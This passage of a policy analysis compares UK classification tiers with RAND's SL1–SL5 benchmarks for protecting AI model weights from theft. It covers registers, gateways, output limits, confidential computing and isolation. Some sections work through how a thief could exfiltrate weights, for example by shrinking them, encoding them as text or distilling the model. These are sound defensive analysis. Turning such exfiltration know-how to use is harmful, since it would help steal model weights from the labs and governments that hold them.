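| Remote work | Screen out of others' view | Approved devices; paper only in exceptional circumstances | No home working | SL2: no weights on laptops; SL5: nearly all work with the weights on site |
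| Disposal | Reconstruction unlikely | Approved equipment, entry in the register | Creator's written approval, DV-cleared witness | SL2: shredding of printed papers |

Approved furniture means products from the catalogue of the National Protective Security Authority, the government body that advises on physical and staff security. A safe from this catalogue suits a document or a removable disk. Weights in use sit on racks of servers, so the server room, or even the whole data centre, has to provide the protection that a safe would.

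RAND wrote its physical measures for such rooms and included search and inspection intervals that the public UK baseline lacks. At SL3, guards search the premises for intruders about every hour, and there is a meticulous search for unauthorised devices about once a month. At SL4, guards and electronic systems prevent even two people from reaching the servers without further approval. At SL5, staff inspect every device on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables.

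The UK's sweeps are meant to protect conversations. The UK government says organisations should consider periodic sweeps for listening devices in office areas that often host SECRET meetings. At TOP SECRET, it expects periodic sweeps of meeting spaces and, if necessary, inspections of furniture and other items that enter the area for signs of tampering. These sweeps alone could miss a device hidden behind a server, and a lab that followed only the SL3 measures could miss a microphone in a meeting room.

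The two schemes have similar rules on personal devices. Staff must remove phones, smartwatches and voice-activated speakers from a room before they discuss SECRET matters or use SECRET equipment, unless their organisation has assessed the risk and allowed an exception. TOP SECRET areas exclude these devices unless they have specific approval. At SL4, RAND bans digital devices in and near the place where the weights are kept, which supports pairing SECRET with SL4.

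The UK rules on remote working mainly restrict where people may work, while the RAND measures restrict where the weights may be stored. An official may take an approved SECRET laptop home. An SL2 lab may let a researcher connect from home, but it keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A lab that did so would not meet the SL2 benchmark.

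The UK texts differ over remote working at TOP SECRET. *Guidance 1.5* allows staff to remove material for remote working in exceptional cases, if the work is essential and senior management accepts the risk. *Guidance 1.3* bans home working and forbids staff to take TOP SECRET material home "under any circumstances". The two are compatible if the exception covers only work at other secure sites. Applying the ban to model weights is sensible because a home offers hardly any of the physical protection that the tier relies on.

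The UK rules are stricter about carrying and disposal. RAND tries to make transfers rare and to have several people approve them, but it says little about the journey itself. At TOP SECRET, two DV-cleared people must escort the material within the UK, and commercial couriers are not allowed. Such rules could become more useful for weights, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require labs to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between the enclosures that hold the weights, and someone has to carry those disks. The SL2 benchmark mentions shredding for disposal, and SL3 adds NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for government contractors that covers the wiping of storage media. Neither level goes as far as requiring a DV-cleared witness.

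Many other UK rules matter little for weights. Staff number each page, avoid handwritten notes and brief colleagues only in suitable rooms because people can read a document, remember it and repeat it, which nobody can do with a terabyte of weights. Such rules are more useful for the know-how behind a model. As RAND notes, know-how spreads through documents, conversation and memory, whereas a lab can keep weights on a few secured servers. For know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle, a stronger form of need-to-know that separates knowledge into closed groups.

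### From a document register to an inventory of weights

A lab could adapt the UK method of counting every copy of a paper document. SECRET and TOP SECRET documents are logged in a Protected Document Registry, which records who has had access to each document and when it is transferred, returned or destroyed. Each printed copy carries a number, such as "2 of 3". At TOP SECRET, staff also hold an annual muster to check that every registered document is where it should be, and make random spot checks during the year.

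For weights, the register might become the following inventory.

| TOP SECRET document | File of weights |
|---|---|
| Reference number | Name and version of the model |
| Copy number | A separate entry for every stored copy, including backups and versions saved during training |
| People who have had access | A log of every person and program that has used the copy |
| Transfers and returns | Moves between servers or sites, and who approved them |
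| Witnessed destruction | Deletion, confirmation by a second person, and what happened to the disk |
| Spot check | Manual review of a random sample of the access log |
| Annual muster | Continuous comparison of the inventory with the actual servers, and a search for copies that are not on it |

The muster changes most when applied to weights. It works for paper because a stolen document is missing from the count. It fails if a thief photocopies the document and returns it, which is why the SECRET controls also cover photocopiers. Weights are normally stolen by copying. If an insider duplicates copy 2 of 3, all three copies will still be in place at the next muster. The lab therefore has to search for a fourth copy as well as check the three it knows about. The SL2 benchmark already requires a lab to either prevent unauthorised copies on its network or search for them regularly.

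A yearly search would still be far too slow. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which a connection carrying 10 billion bits a second can move in 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. A thief could make more than 39,000 copies, one after another, between two annual musters, and four between hourly searches. If a theft is equally likely on any day, the next annual muster comes six months later on average, by which time the thief may have run the model, passed it on or deleted the evidence.

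The rules for paper documents also have an exemption that would be dangerous for model weights. SECRET documents need no entry in the register if staff keep them for five days or less, and *Guidance 1.5* lets security advisers permit the same for TOP SECRET working papers that staff destroy within five days of printing. A temporary copy of the weights on a researcher's server could be transferred out of the building hundreds of times in five days, so the inventory should list every copy from the moment it exists.

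Searches that look only for exact duplicates can also miss altered copies. According to RAND, models still perform decently when each weight takes up only four bits, so a thief could shrink the file to avoid detection. Decoys may help. At SL3, the lab can place a fake copy on a server that no employee has any reason to open and raise an alarm when somebody does, though many of the experts doubted that such traps work.

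The lab should immediately treat an unlisted copy as a possible theft, rather than as an error to correct at the next stocktake. For a TOP SECRET incident, the UK government requires an alert to the responsible minister and the Cabinet Office. But an inventory covers only the lab's own machines, so it cannot find a copy on a thief's computer. Requiring approval before each copy is therefore a more important control for weights than counting copies afterwards, but it protects them only if the lab's systems make unapproved copying impossible.

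## Comparing the controls on networks, computers and encryption

A lab can block unapproved copying of weights by controlling the boundary of the network that holds them, or by restricting what people and programs may do with them inside that network. The UK tiers concentrate on the boundary. The RAND levels cover both and also limit how much data may cross the boundary, which matters a great deal because weights are such large files.

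### The electronic rows of the UK table

The UK government sets its electronic controls in the same *Guidance 1.5* table as its physical ones.

| Control | OFFICIAL | SECRET adds | TOP SECRET adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Protection in line with the Cyber Assessment Framework | Physical security suited to SECRET; Enhanced Grade encryption on devices outside it | Physical security suited to TOP SECRET; High Grade encryption on devices outside it |
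| Office and collaboration software | Cloud products, set up according to official guidance | A provider with a continuing assurance function; mostly local storage | Segregated networks with cross-domain solutions at the edges |
| Data in transit | Encrypted email, with filters for spam and malware | Cross-domain solutions for everything that enters or leaves; accredited shared services or Enhanced Grade encryption | Accredited shared services or High Grade encryption |
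| IT systems | Risk assessment | Accreditation against the SECRET threat; very limited exchange with systems outside the tier | Accreditation against the TOP SECRET threat; custom design advice if necessary |
| Removable media | As little use as possible | Encryption, unless the media have physical protection throughout their life | The same rule |

The Cyber Assessment Framework is the NCSC's set of principles for judging an organisation's cyber security. The OFFICIAL column cites the principles on risk, access and data. Accreditation is a formal decision that a system is secure enough to hold information at a given tier.

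In the PDF edition, the UK government lists segregated networks (those kept apart from others) only under TOP SECRET. The table doesn't explicitly require dedicated hardware for SECRET either. But a SECRET system needs a gateway for all its traffic and has very limited contact with other tiers, so in practice it will usually have a network of its own.

The UK government wrote several of these rows with office work in mind. The table mentions mostly local storage and segregated networks in its row on collaboration software, and it gives the rule on gateways in its row on email, although that rule covers "all ingress and egress". It is reasonable to extend these controls to a cluster of AI servers, but the table has no row for one.

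At OFFICIAL, the UK government relies on assured commercial products for technical controls, with no custom development. RAND gives similar advice for its lower levels, because an organisation with a modest security budget is more likely to add flaws than remove them by building its own tools. This supports pairing OFFICIAL with SL2. The two schemes also move beyond standard products at about the same level. SECRET systems may need special design advice from the NCSC, and at SL4 RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or software at critical points.

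### Cloud services

The UK rules permit cloud services at OFFICIAL. At SECRET, storage is "generally" local, which allows exceptions such as a cloud service built for that tier, but not an ordinary commercial account.

RAND's restrictions tighten more gradually. A standard cloud service is enough for SL1 and meets the SL2 rule on guarded data centres. At SL3, the cloud network must be one dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and the machines that hold the weights cannot run other organisations' work. At SL4, the lab's hardware needs at least its own room. RAND suspected in 2024 that no standard cloud service could meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised one might.

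The standard cloud therefore stops being an option at SECRET in the UK scheme and, for storing weights, at SL3 in RAND's. SL3's dedicated cloud has no obvious place in the UK table, just as SL3 fell between two UK tiers in the comparison of attackers.

### Encryption grades and key lengths

Enhanced Grade and High Grade are levels of assurance for encryption products. The UK table uses both terms without defining them. The Ministry of Defence's *Rule 22*, last updated in October 2023 and marked as under review, requires only good industry practice at OFFICIAL. For SECRET and above, it requires high-assurance systems, known in government as Crypt-Key, which the NCSC assesses independently.

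The boundary between the two higher grades is less clear. The ministry's rule treats SECRET and all higher tiers alike, whereas the table gives each tier its own grade. WiredGov's *Next generation of Ectocryp Blue is certified* (2015) describes an Airbus product as high grade and suitable for "Secret and above", so SECRET users could evidently buy High Grade too. Most likely, High Grade is the stronger of the two and a SECRET system may exceed its minimum. It is unclear whether every Enhanced Grade product also counts as Crypt-Key.

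*National Cyber Security Centre publishes Design guidelines for high assurance products*, a summary of NCSC design advice by the law firm Wiggin, says these products are meant to resist "elevated threats", which only large, well-funded groups can carry out, such as high-end organised crime and state-sponsored groups. These groups correspond roughly to RAND's OC3 and OC4.

RAND mostly specifies key length. SL1 asks for at least 128 bits and SL2 for at least 256, with all keys in a dedicated management system. Nobody can guess a 256-bit key by trying every value, so a capable attacker will probably look for a mistake in the software or steal the key instead. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. Two products with equally long keys can therefore offer very different protection against a state. Independent assessment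 is better evidence of that protection than key length, which makes the UK approach stronger on this point.

RAND is stricter about where encryption applies. From SL2, the lab encrypts the weights wherever it stores them. At SECRET and TOP SECRET, the UK government normally relies on the building to protect stored data and specifies the higher grades of encryption for devices outside that protection. If a technician takes a disk from a SECRET server room, its contents may be readable unless the organisation has also encrypted the disks inside the room, which would be wise for weights.

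At SL5, RAND also rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key, so a lab that loses the key permanently loses that copy of the weights. The public UK table has no such rule.

Even if the stored files are encrypted, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read them from memory.

### Cross-domain solutions

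A cross-domain solution is a controlled gateway that inspects whatever passes between networks of different sensitivity. It blocks all flows by default, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2025). If an organisation enforces the controls poorly, an attacker may steal data, open a hidden channel, alter audit logs or use a weak network as a route into a sensitive one.

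The networks on either side are called security domains. The Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9* defines a domain by its highest protective marking, its security policy and its owner. Two SECRET networks may therefore be separate domains if a department owns one and a contractor owns the other. Weights that move between them would then have to pass through boundary protection.

The NCSC changed its advice on gateways in May 2026 and now wants organisations to design the whole path that data takes. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the path as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data as it moves. For a model's answers, the pipeline might convert each answer to plain text, remove hidden formatting, check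 its length and confirm that the recipient may have it.

The NCSC is also retiring its older designs for importing and exporting data. The UK table dates from 2024 and still refers to well-configured cross-domain "solutions", so a department building a SECRET system now should read that line together with the newer guidance. The NCSC wrote the newer guidance for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy previously unknown flaws and combine several attacks. Such attackers are much closer to OC4 than to the opportunists of OC2, which supports pairing SECRET with SL4.

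Inspection works better for documents than for weights. For manual exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian Signals Directorate recommended in September 2025 that staff check protective markings and carry out further tests, such as validating digital signatures and searching all text for keywords. Anything that fails goes into quarantine until somebody reviews it. A file of weights contains billions of numbers and no keywords to find, and a thief can remove its marking, encrypt it and split it into pieces.

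A gateway that lets through only short pieces of plain text is much harder to abuse, but an attacker who controls the server behind it could still encode the weights as text and send them out a little at a time. To stop this, the gateway would have to flag each piece as suspicious, and a patient attacker can make the pieces look ordinary.

### Narrow interfaces at SL3

RAND tries to prevent the theft at an earlier stage. At SL3, authorised users reach the weights only through an interface that makes them hard to copy. RAND offers three ways to do this:

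- Users may call only functions that the security team has reviewed. A customer sends text and receives text. A trusted researcher who is fine-tuning the model can send data through it and receive the results, along with the signals needed for training, without seeing the weights.
- Users may run any code they like on a server that strictly limits its total output, for example to 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.
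- Users may work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

The review in the first option has to be thorough, because a function that looks harmless can leak all the weights. Even if it returns only one weight per call, a program can call it billions of times. RAND also warns that much existing software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives full access to the weights, and so fits none of the three options.

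For the second option, RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a model of 2 TB (2,000 GB), the 1 percent limit allows 20 GB a year. Two researchers using their full quotas would exceed that limit by taking out 24 GB, and all 50 could take out 600 GB. Individual quotas therefore can't replace a limit on the total, especially if an intruder might take over many accounts.

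The UK table has no equivalent to these interfaces. Its controls at SECRET include a very careful risk assessment before an organisation enables new functions. That assessment could lead a security team to a similar design, but the table doesn't require such a design. Under the UK system, cleared users with a need to know can normally read the document.

### Isolation and confidential computing at SL4

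At SL4, the lab keeps each copy of the weights in what RAND calls a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre. The setup has few, carefully managed connections to the outside. If the setup is a data centre, the lab's own offices count as outside.

Several of the defences are physical. Staff remove cameras, speakers and wireless modules, and fill USB ports with epoxy. Requests and answers pass through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. The lab also limits the output rate in hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise the limit. RAND suggests limiting total output at SL4 to 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. This limit applies to every network connection, while the 1 percent limit at SL3 applies to one kind of interface, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

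The lab can also send its logs through a data diode, a hardware device that passes data in only one direction, to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them. It constantly tests the setup's isolation by running a program inside it that tries to copy itself out to the internet.

Confidential computing deals with the problem of weights in memory. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that is sealed off from the rest of the computer. In RAND's version, it works as follows:

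1. The sealed area generates an encryption key and never releases it.
2. The lab encrypts the weights with that key.
3. The sealed area accepts only code that the lab has specified in advance, audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the area, runs the model and outputs only the answer.

An administrator who copies an encrypted disk gets an unreadable file. Confidential computing extends that protection to data in use. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step, which was a rare consensus at the upper security levels. In 2024, however, the technology was still immature on the specialised processors that run AI models, and it did not protect against physical attacks. A lab that relies on it should check whether its own hardware now protects against them.

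The public UK table does not list output limits or confidential computing. SECRET has a clear counterpart to SL4's managed boundary, but its minimum controls would allow a cleared administrator to read the weights on the server. An organisation that wants SL4 protection on a SECRET network would have to add output limits and confidential computing itself.

### Complete isolation at SL5

RAND gives two options for storing weights at SL5. The first is a completely isolated network. Data leaves it rarely, and only after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. The lab moves the data on encrypted media that hold at most 1% of the full weights, or 20 GB for a 2 TB model. No more than 50 GB a month may leave by all routes combined, including disks and paper.

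The second option is a new kind of sealed device that stores the weights and can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting the weights. Banks and internet authorities already protect small secret keys in hardware security modules, and RAND proposed a version for AI models. It considered this far more robust than its other measures but knew of no working example in 2024. One unanswered question was how such devices could exchange data quickly enough to run a large model.

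SL5 also includes defences against side channels, which are unintended signals such as a computer's timing, power use or radio emissions. If a calculation takes slightly longer for some weights than for others, an attacker who measures many responses may learn something about the weights. RAND's remedies are random noise, added delays and calculations whose running time doesn't depend on the weights. The lab also uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for the hardware that the weights' security depends on.

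Since any of these defences may fail, RAND asks for independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. The UK table mentions defence in depth for storing SECRET material but does not specify a number of layers.

| RAND measure | Nearest public UK control | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage (SL2) | Enhanced Grade at SECRET, High Grade at TOP SECRET | The UK has stronger product assurance but normally relies on buildings for stored data |
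| Narrow interfaces (SL3) | Risk assessment before new functions at SECRET | The UK sets no rule against direct reading by authorised users |
| Isolated storage with managed connections (SL4) | Cross-domain solutions at SECRET | A close match |
| Output limit in hardware (SL4) | None | The UK controls what leaves but sets no total |
| Confidential computing (SL4) | None | SL4 keeps the weights sealed during use |
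| Completely isolated network (SL5) | Segregated networks at TOP SECRET | The UK networks may have gateways at their edges |
| Side-channel defences (SL5) | None in the table | Classified guidance may cover them |
| Verified hardware (SL5) | Independent assessment of encryption products | The UK assessment covers encryption, not AI processors |

### How much data an output limit lets out

A cross-domain solution checks the data leaving a network, while an output limit caps the amount. The following figures are illustrative and assume 2 TB of model weights and a thief who can use the connection's full capacity.

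A 10 Gbps connection would transfer the weights in about 27 minutes. At 1 GB a day, the theft would take about five and a half years. By then the model might be obsolete, and the lab would have had about 2,000 days to notice the theft.

A popular service cannot work within a limit of 1 GB a day. If it sends a million answers an hour and each is 4 kB, it sends 4 GB an hour, or 96 GB a day. A limit just high enough for this traffic would allow the weights to be copied out in about 21 days.

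| Limit | Output per day | Time for 2 TB | Time for a 500 GB version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10 Gbit/s line | 108 TB | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Just enough for the service | 96 GB | 21 days | 5 days |
| SL5 network, 50 GB a month | About 1.6 GB | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| 1 GB a day | 1 GB | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |
| SL4, 5 percent a year | About 0.27 GB | 20 years | 5 years |

The last column assumes that the thief first shrinks each weight from 16 bits to four. RAND advises labs to base the limit on this smaller size and then allow a further margin, since part of a model may be useful to a thief.

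For a model of this size, SL5's limit for the isolated network allows about six times as much data as the SL4 limit. However, several people have to approve each transfer at SL5, whereas the SL4 limit covers continuous network traffic, which may leave without anyone looking at it. SL5 also includes the SL4 measures, so the stricter SL4 limit still applies to any network connection.

The table is pessimistic in assuming that a thief would use all of the service's capacity. That would leave none for customers, and somebody would notice within minutes. A thief who used a tenth of it would need about seven months. Disguising the weights as ordinary sentences would take longer still, because readable text carries less information than raw data. An output limit therefore gives the monitoring systems time to detect the theft, and the gateway makes each byte less useful to the thief.

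For a busy service, the SL4 limit is still far too tight. Five percent of 2 TB is 100 GB a year, enough for about 2,850 answers an hour. To send a million answers an hour, the lab would need about 350 protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. Someone who broke into one of them would get very little, but an attacker who found a flaw common to all could take a different piece from each and again have the full weights in about 21 days.

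RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The arithmetic suggests that which group is right depends largely on how the lab uses the model. A tight limit is workable for a research team that needs a few charts and test results a day, but not for a service open to the public.

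A thief can imitate the model instead of copying it, by putting many questions to a public service and training his own model on the answers. No practical limit on output would stop him, because he needs far less data than the weights contain. RAND recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions at SL3 and making small random changes to outputs at SL4, but considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than its other measures. A UK gateway would let the answers through, because both the answers and the user are permitted.

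### Five environments for a model

RAND designed its benchmarks for five environments: training, research, internal use, a public interface, and on-premises use, where another organisation runs the model on its own site. A lab may need different protection in each, and the UK controls suit some much better than others.

| Environment | Under SECRET controls | Under TOP SECRET controls | Main difficulty |
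|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Possible | Possible | A very large accredited computing site |
| Research | Possible | Possible, but slow | Outside software and the export of results |
| Internal use | Yes, for users on the same network | Yes, for users on the same network | Staff elsewhere lose access |
| Public interface | Hardly | No | Constant answers to outsiders |
| On-premises | Yes, at a suitable government site | Yes, at a suitable government site | The lab gives up a copy |

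Although training is a huge operation, it is relatively easy to isolate, because very little data has to leave the network until the model is finished. A strict output limit therefore barely hinders it. RAND expects labs at SL5 to train on a completely isolated network. The hard part is accrediting and guarding a site large enough to train a leading model, and updating its software without an ordinary internet connection.

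Research is more awkward because researchers constantly add new tools. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass the strict review at SL4, because it uses so many outside components. On a SECRET network, every new package would also have to come through the gateway. A lab could reduce the burden by running most experiments on small, less sensitive models and reserving the classified network for work that needs the full weights.

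Internal use works well if the users are on the same network as the model. A SECRET analyst can then ask a question and read the answer without anything leaving the tier. If the lab's ordinary office staff want to use the same model, each answer has to go out through the gateway, and the output limit applies to them as it does to anyone else.

A public interface conflicts with the purpose of the higher tiers. At SECRET, exchange outside the tier has to be highly constrained, and the UK government allows sharing only with specific users or groups whose identity the receiving systems have robustly verified. A gateway that releases millions of answers to strangers every day gives an attacker many opportunities to test it, even if the lab argues that only the weights are SECRET and the answers are not. RAND believed in 2024 that standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected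 system against a determined and capable state. A narrow service for a few known organisations may be feasible, since the NCSC's new approach covers requests to services in other environments, according to Digital Watch.

On-premises use is probably the best fit for a government. A department could bring the weights onto its classified network once and run the model there, with users, questions and answers in the same tier. Little traffic would leave the network, so the department could add an SL4 output limit without much inconvenience.

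The arrangement is riskier for the lab, because a second organisation now holds a copy that the lab can no longer monitor. RAND's SL4 benchmark forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected setup, which seems to rule out giving a department an ordinary file. At SL5, RAND would address this by putting on-premises models in the proposed sealed devices, so that the host could use the model but not extract it. Until such devices exist, the lab has to trust the department's administrators as much as its own, and the department should seal the weights as far as its hardware allows, even though its tier doesn't require it.

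## Whether TOP SECRET protection amounts to SL5

Three of the RAND benchmarks name American government standards, and the one for SL5 refers to the rules for classified information. These standards provide a second way to match the levels with the tiers, besides comparing attackers. The two methods give very different answers for SL4. Although both methods pair SL5 with TOP SECRET, the published rules suggest that a TOP SECRET site would lack several items on the SL5 list.

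### The American standards in the benchmarks

At SL3, RAND calls for the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent. This standard, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers how contractors should protect Controlled Unclassified Information on their own systems. Such information is not classified, but American law or policy limits who may have it. RAND also expected labs to follow the top level of CMMC 2.0, the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors, once the department had finished defining that level. It covers the same kind of information but is designed to protect against skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time.

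At SL4, a lab should have the controls that FedRAMP High requires, though it doesn't need the certificate. FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services. Its strictest baseline, High, covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI). Sensitive Compartmented Information is intelligence that US agencies restrict to named compartments, usually to protect a source or a method. Compartments are an additional restriction rather than a grade above Top Secret, so someone with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate approval for each one.

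The UK government reserves TOP SECRET for information whose compromise could cause "exceptionally grave damage", which is also the American test for Top Secret. The two governments conventionally treat their Top Secret grades as equivalent, and their Secret grades too. Each protects the other's documents at the matching grade, but their rules do not necessarily contain the same measures.

The UK also puts some of its most sensitive material into codeword compartments. Its best-known system for intelligence is STRAP. The closest UK equivalent of TS/SCI is therefore TOP SECRET with a codeword, rather than TOP SECRET alone. The detailed STRAP rules are not public, so an outsider cannot check how closely they follow the American ones. If model weights were put in a compartment, a person would need to be on a controlled list to access them, as well as having Developed Vetting and a plausible need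 to know.

US and UK markings correspond less closely below the classified grades. US unclassified information belongs at OFFICIAL, the lowest UK tier, and controlled unclassified information overlaps most with OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

| RAND level | Named US standard | Nearest UK tier for the data it covers | Nearest tier by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SP 800-171 | OFFICIAL, often OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Between OFFICIAL and SECRET |
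| SL4 | FedRAMP High | OFFICIAL, at its upper end | SECRET, in aim |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to TS/SCI | TOP SECRET with a codeword | TOP SECRET, in aim |

### Why SL4 names a standard for unclassified data

If we compared only the named standards, SL3 and SL4 would both correspond to OFFICIAL, and no security level would correspond to SECRET. That is hard to accept for SL4, because the attackers it is meant to stop include many foreign intelligence agencies, and OFFICIAL gives no assurance against them.

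The mismatch probably arises because FedRAMP sorts data by how much harm its loss would do, not by who might try to take it. FedRAMP High is also only one entry in a long benchmark. For its SL4 insider programme, RAND drew on American rules for classified data and nuclear weapons staff. RAND doesn't give a practical reason for using FedRAMP, but one may be that a company can adopt FedRAMP controls by itself and carry on serving customers, whereas it normally needs a government sponsor to get its systems accredited for classified work.

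The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same choice as RAND. It recommends protecting unreleased weights with NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework or a rough equivalent, such as SP 800-172 or the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53. Companies can apply all of these to unclassified systems. The standard a framework names is therefore weak evidence of which attackers its designers had in mind, and SECRET remains the nearest tier to SL4.

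The table is still useful for spotting overstated security claims. A lab that offers FedRAMP High as proof of SECRET-grade security is citing a standard for data at the upper end of OFFICIAL. It would also have to show that it meets the rest of the SL4 benchmark, and even then nobody would have accredited its system against the threats expected at SECRET.

### TS/SCI as one entry among 18

RAND's overview of the SL5 benchmark has 18 entries. One is TS/SCI protection, another includes every measure from SL1 to SL4, and the other 16 are further requirements. Some of these surely overlap with TS/SCI protection, since guards and isolated networks are common at TS/SCI sites. The number of entries therefore does not prove that TS/SCI falls short of SL5, and the individual entries are better evidence.

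The public TOP SECRET baseline is strong on isolation. The UK government requires Secure Isolated Networks and forbids staff from emailing information outside them. The baseline includes much less that corresponds to RAND's requirement for eight independent security layers.

In RAND's test, reviewers attack each layer separately and treat the whole system's security as having failed if any one layer fails, even if seven others hold. The test is meant to ensure that the system can survive an attacker who can exploit several unknown software flaws. Suppose such an attacker has a 30 percent chance of beating any one layer. The last column adds a 1 in 100 chance of a weakness that defeats all the layers at once, such as a supplier whose software runs in all of them.

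| Layers | Chance of beating all, if fully independent | With a 1 in 100 chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 9% | 9.9% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.007% | 1.0% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why the layers' independence matters more than their number. Going from four layers to eight cuts the risk more than a hundredfold if the layers share no weakness, but by less than half if they do. The public UK baseline includes no test of independence, so a TOP SECRET site might have eight separate layers or three that all depend on one administrator.

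RAND's limits on suppliers address this shared weakness. At SL5, software and hardware should come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source. The TOP SECRET baseline partly implies this, since staff may use only approved IT and security equipment, and the organisation has to source even furniture appropriately. But a cluster of AI servers depends on chips that very few companies can design. RAND wanted a source-code audit of all hardware even at SL4. It noted in 2024 that network cards and graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) were a particularly large gap, and TOP SECRET approval alone would not close it.

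SL5 also includes an active search for crucial vulnerabilities that nobody has reported yet. For this, the lab uses the security team it should already have at SL4, which has about 100 people, including at least ten who have worked on state-grade attacks and some who can find flaws of worldwide importance. At TOP SECRET, the UK government expects accreditation and, where necessary, specialist design advice, but the public baseline does not require each site to search for unknown flaws. A national agency could do this more efficiently for many sites at once, though it would probably concentrate on common office systems rather than AI software.

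The ban on recovering lost keys is the SL5 requirement that fits UK practice least well. It removes a route attackers could use, but at TOP SECRET nobody may destroy an asset without written approval from its creator. If a department loses the only key to a set of weights, it has in effect destroyed that copy without approval. The department could avoid this by obtaining the creator's agreement and storing a second copy under a different key at another TOP SECRET site before any key is lost.

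RAND also puts security well above availability. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault in a service. The UK accepts similar inconvenience by banning home working and commercial couriers, but its public baseline has no equivalent rule for repairs. A government may have good reasons to resist such a rule. If ministers rely on a model during a crisis, losing it for two days could do serious harm, whereas a lab would mostly lose money.

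The public TOP SECRET baseline contains none of these five measures in full, although it covers part of the rules on suppliers and availability. The classified guidance may well add others. Measures specific to AI, such as making every answer take the same time to compute, seem less likely to appear there, since people writing general rules for secret information had little reason to include them.

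### What the experts' disagreement does to the comparison

How much these gaps matter depends on which of RAND's experts are right. Some thought the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker. If so, a TOP SECRET site needs only a few additions, chiefly the interfaces that make weights hard to copy, and the rest of the SL5 list is unnecessary. Others thought nothing can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case the difference between TOP SECRET and SL5 hardly matters because top state attackers would defeat both.

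The cases of most practical interest lie between these positions, where the extra measures improve security somewhat. The experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones improve security most, so it is unclear whether a TOP SECRET site that lacked three SL5 measures would be almost as secure as one that had them, or far weaker. The measures that most hinder productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial.

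Public records can't show whether TOP SECRET protection amounts to SL5. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known cases include severe breaches at American intelligence agencies, which is a reason to doubt that the SL3 measures are enough, but nobody outside government can count the attacks that failed.

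### From "not possible" to a first design

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". TS/SCI sites already existed, and if their protection had been enough for SL5, RAND could have told labs to copy them. Its conclusion therefore implies that TS/SCI protection fell short. This inference is stronger for a model in use than for stored weights, because RAND's difficulty was mainly with running models for users under SL5 conditions, and an encrypted disk in a TOP SECRET vault is much easier to defend.

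RAND left out measures that needed new research or might not be feasible. The remaining measures still required a lot of engineering, including building sealed devices for storing and running models. RAND expected labs to need help from the national security community to complete this work.

Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposed a national programme to do this work in 2025, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint security operations. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could make full use of the most advanced AI and also defend it against a capable state's top-priority attacks. Some government sites may be secure enough but too small, or short of the electricity and cooling that a leading model needs. The plan therefore starts with a study of whether existing government and commercial sites could be adapted.

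Small pilot sites would come next, running finished models but not training new ones. They could also secure a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. American intelligence and military agencies would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them through unknown software flaws and physical break-ins, because commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods.

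Nevo also wants the government to release more of its technology for resisting physical tampering, some of which it has declined to share. A government site may therefore already have protections that no private lab can buy, which is another reason not to judge TOP SECRET practice by the public text alone.

A year later, RAND was more optimistic about facilities that run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out an SL5 design for these facilities and concludes that organisations can build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links and relies on mathematical proof for its most important components. Users have to accept limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access.

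This changes the 2024 verdict for running a finished model, but not for training or research, which need frequent software changes. The design has not been built, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step. It is still the most relevant development so far for a UK department that wants to run a model on its own premises, because the department could accept fixed software far more easily than a lab could. The department would still have to build the extra protections into its TOP SECRET site.

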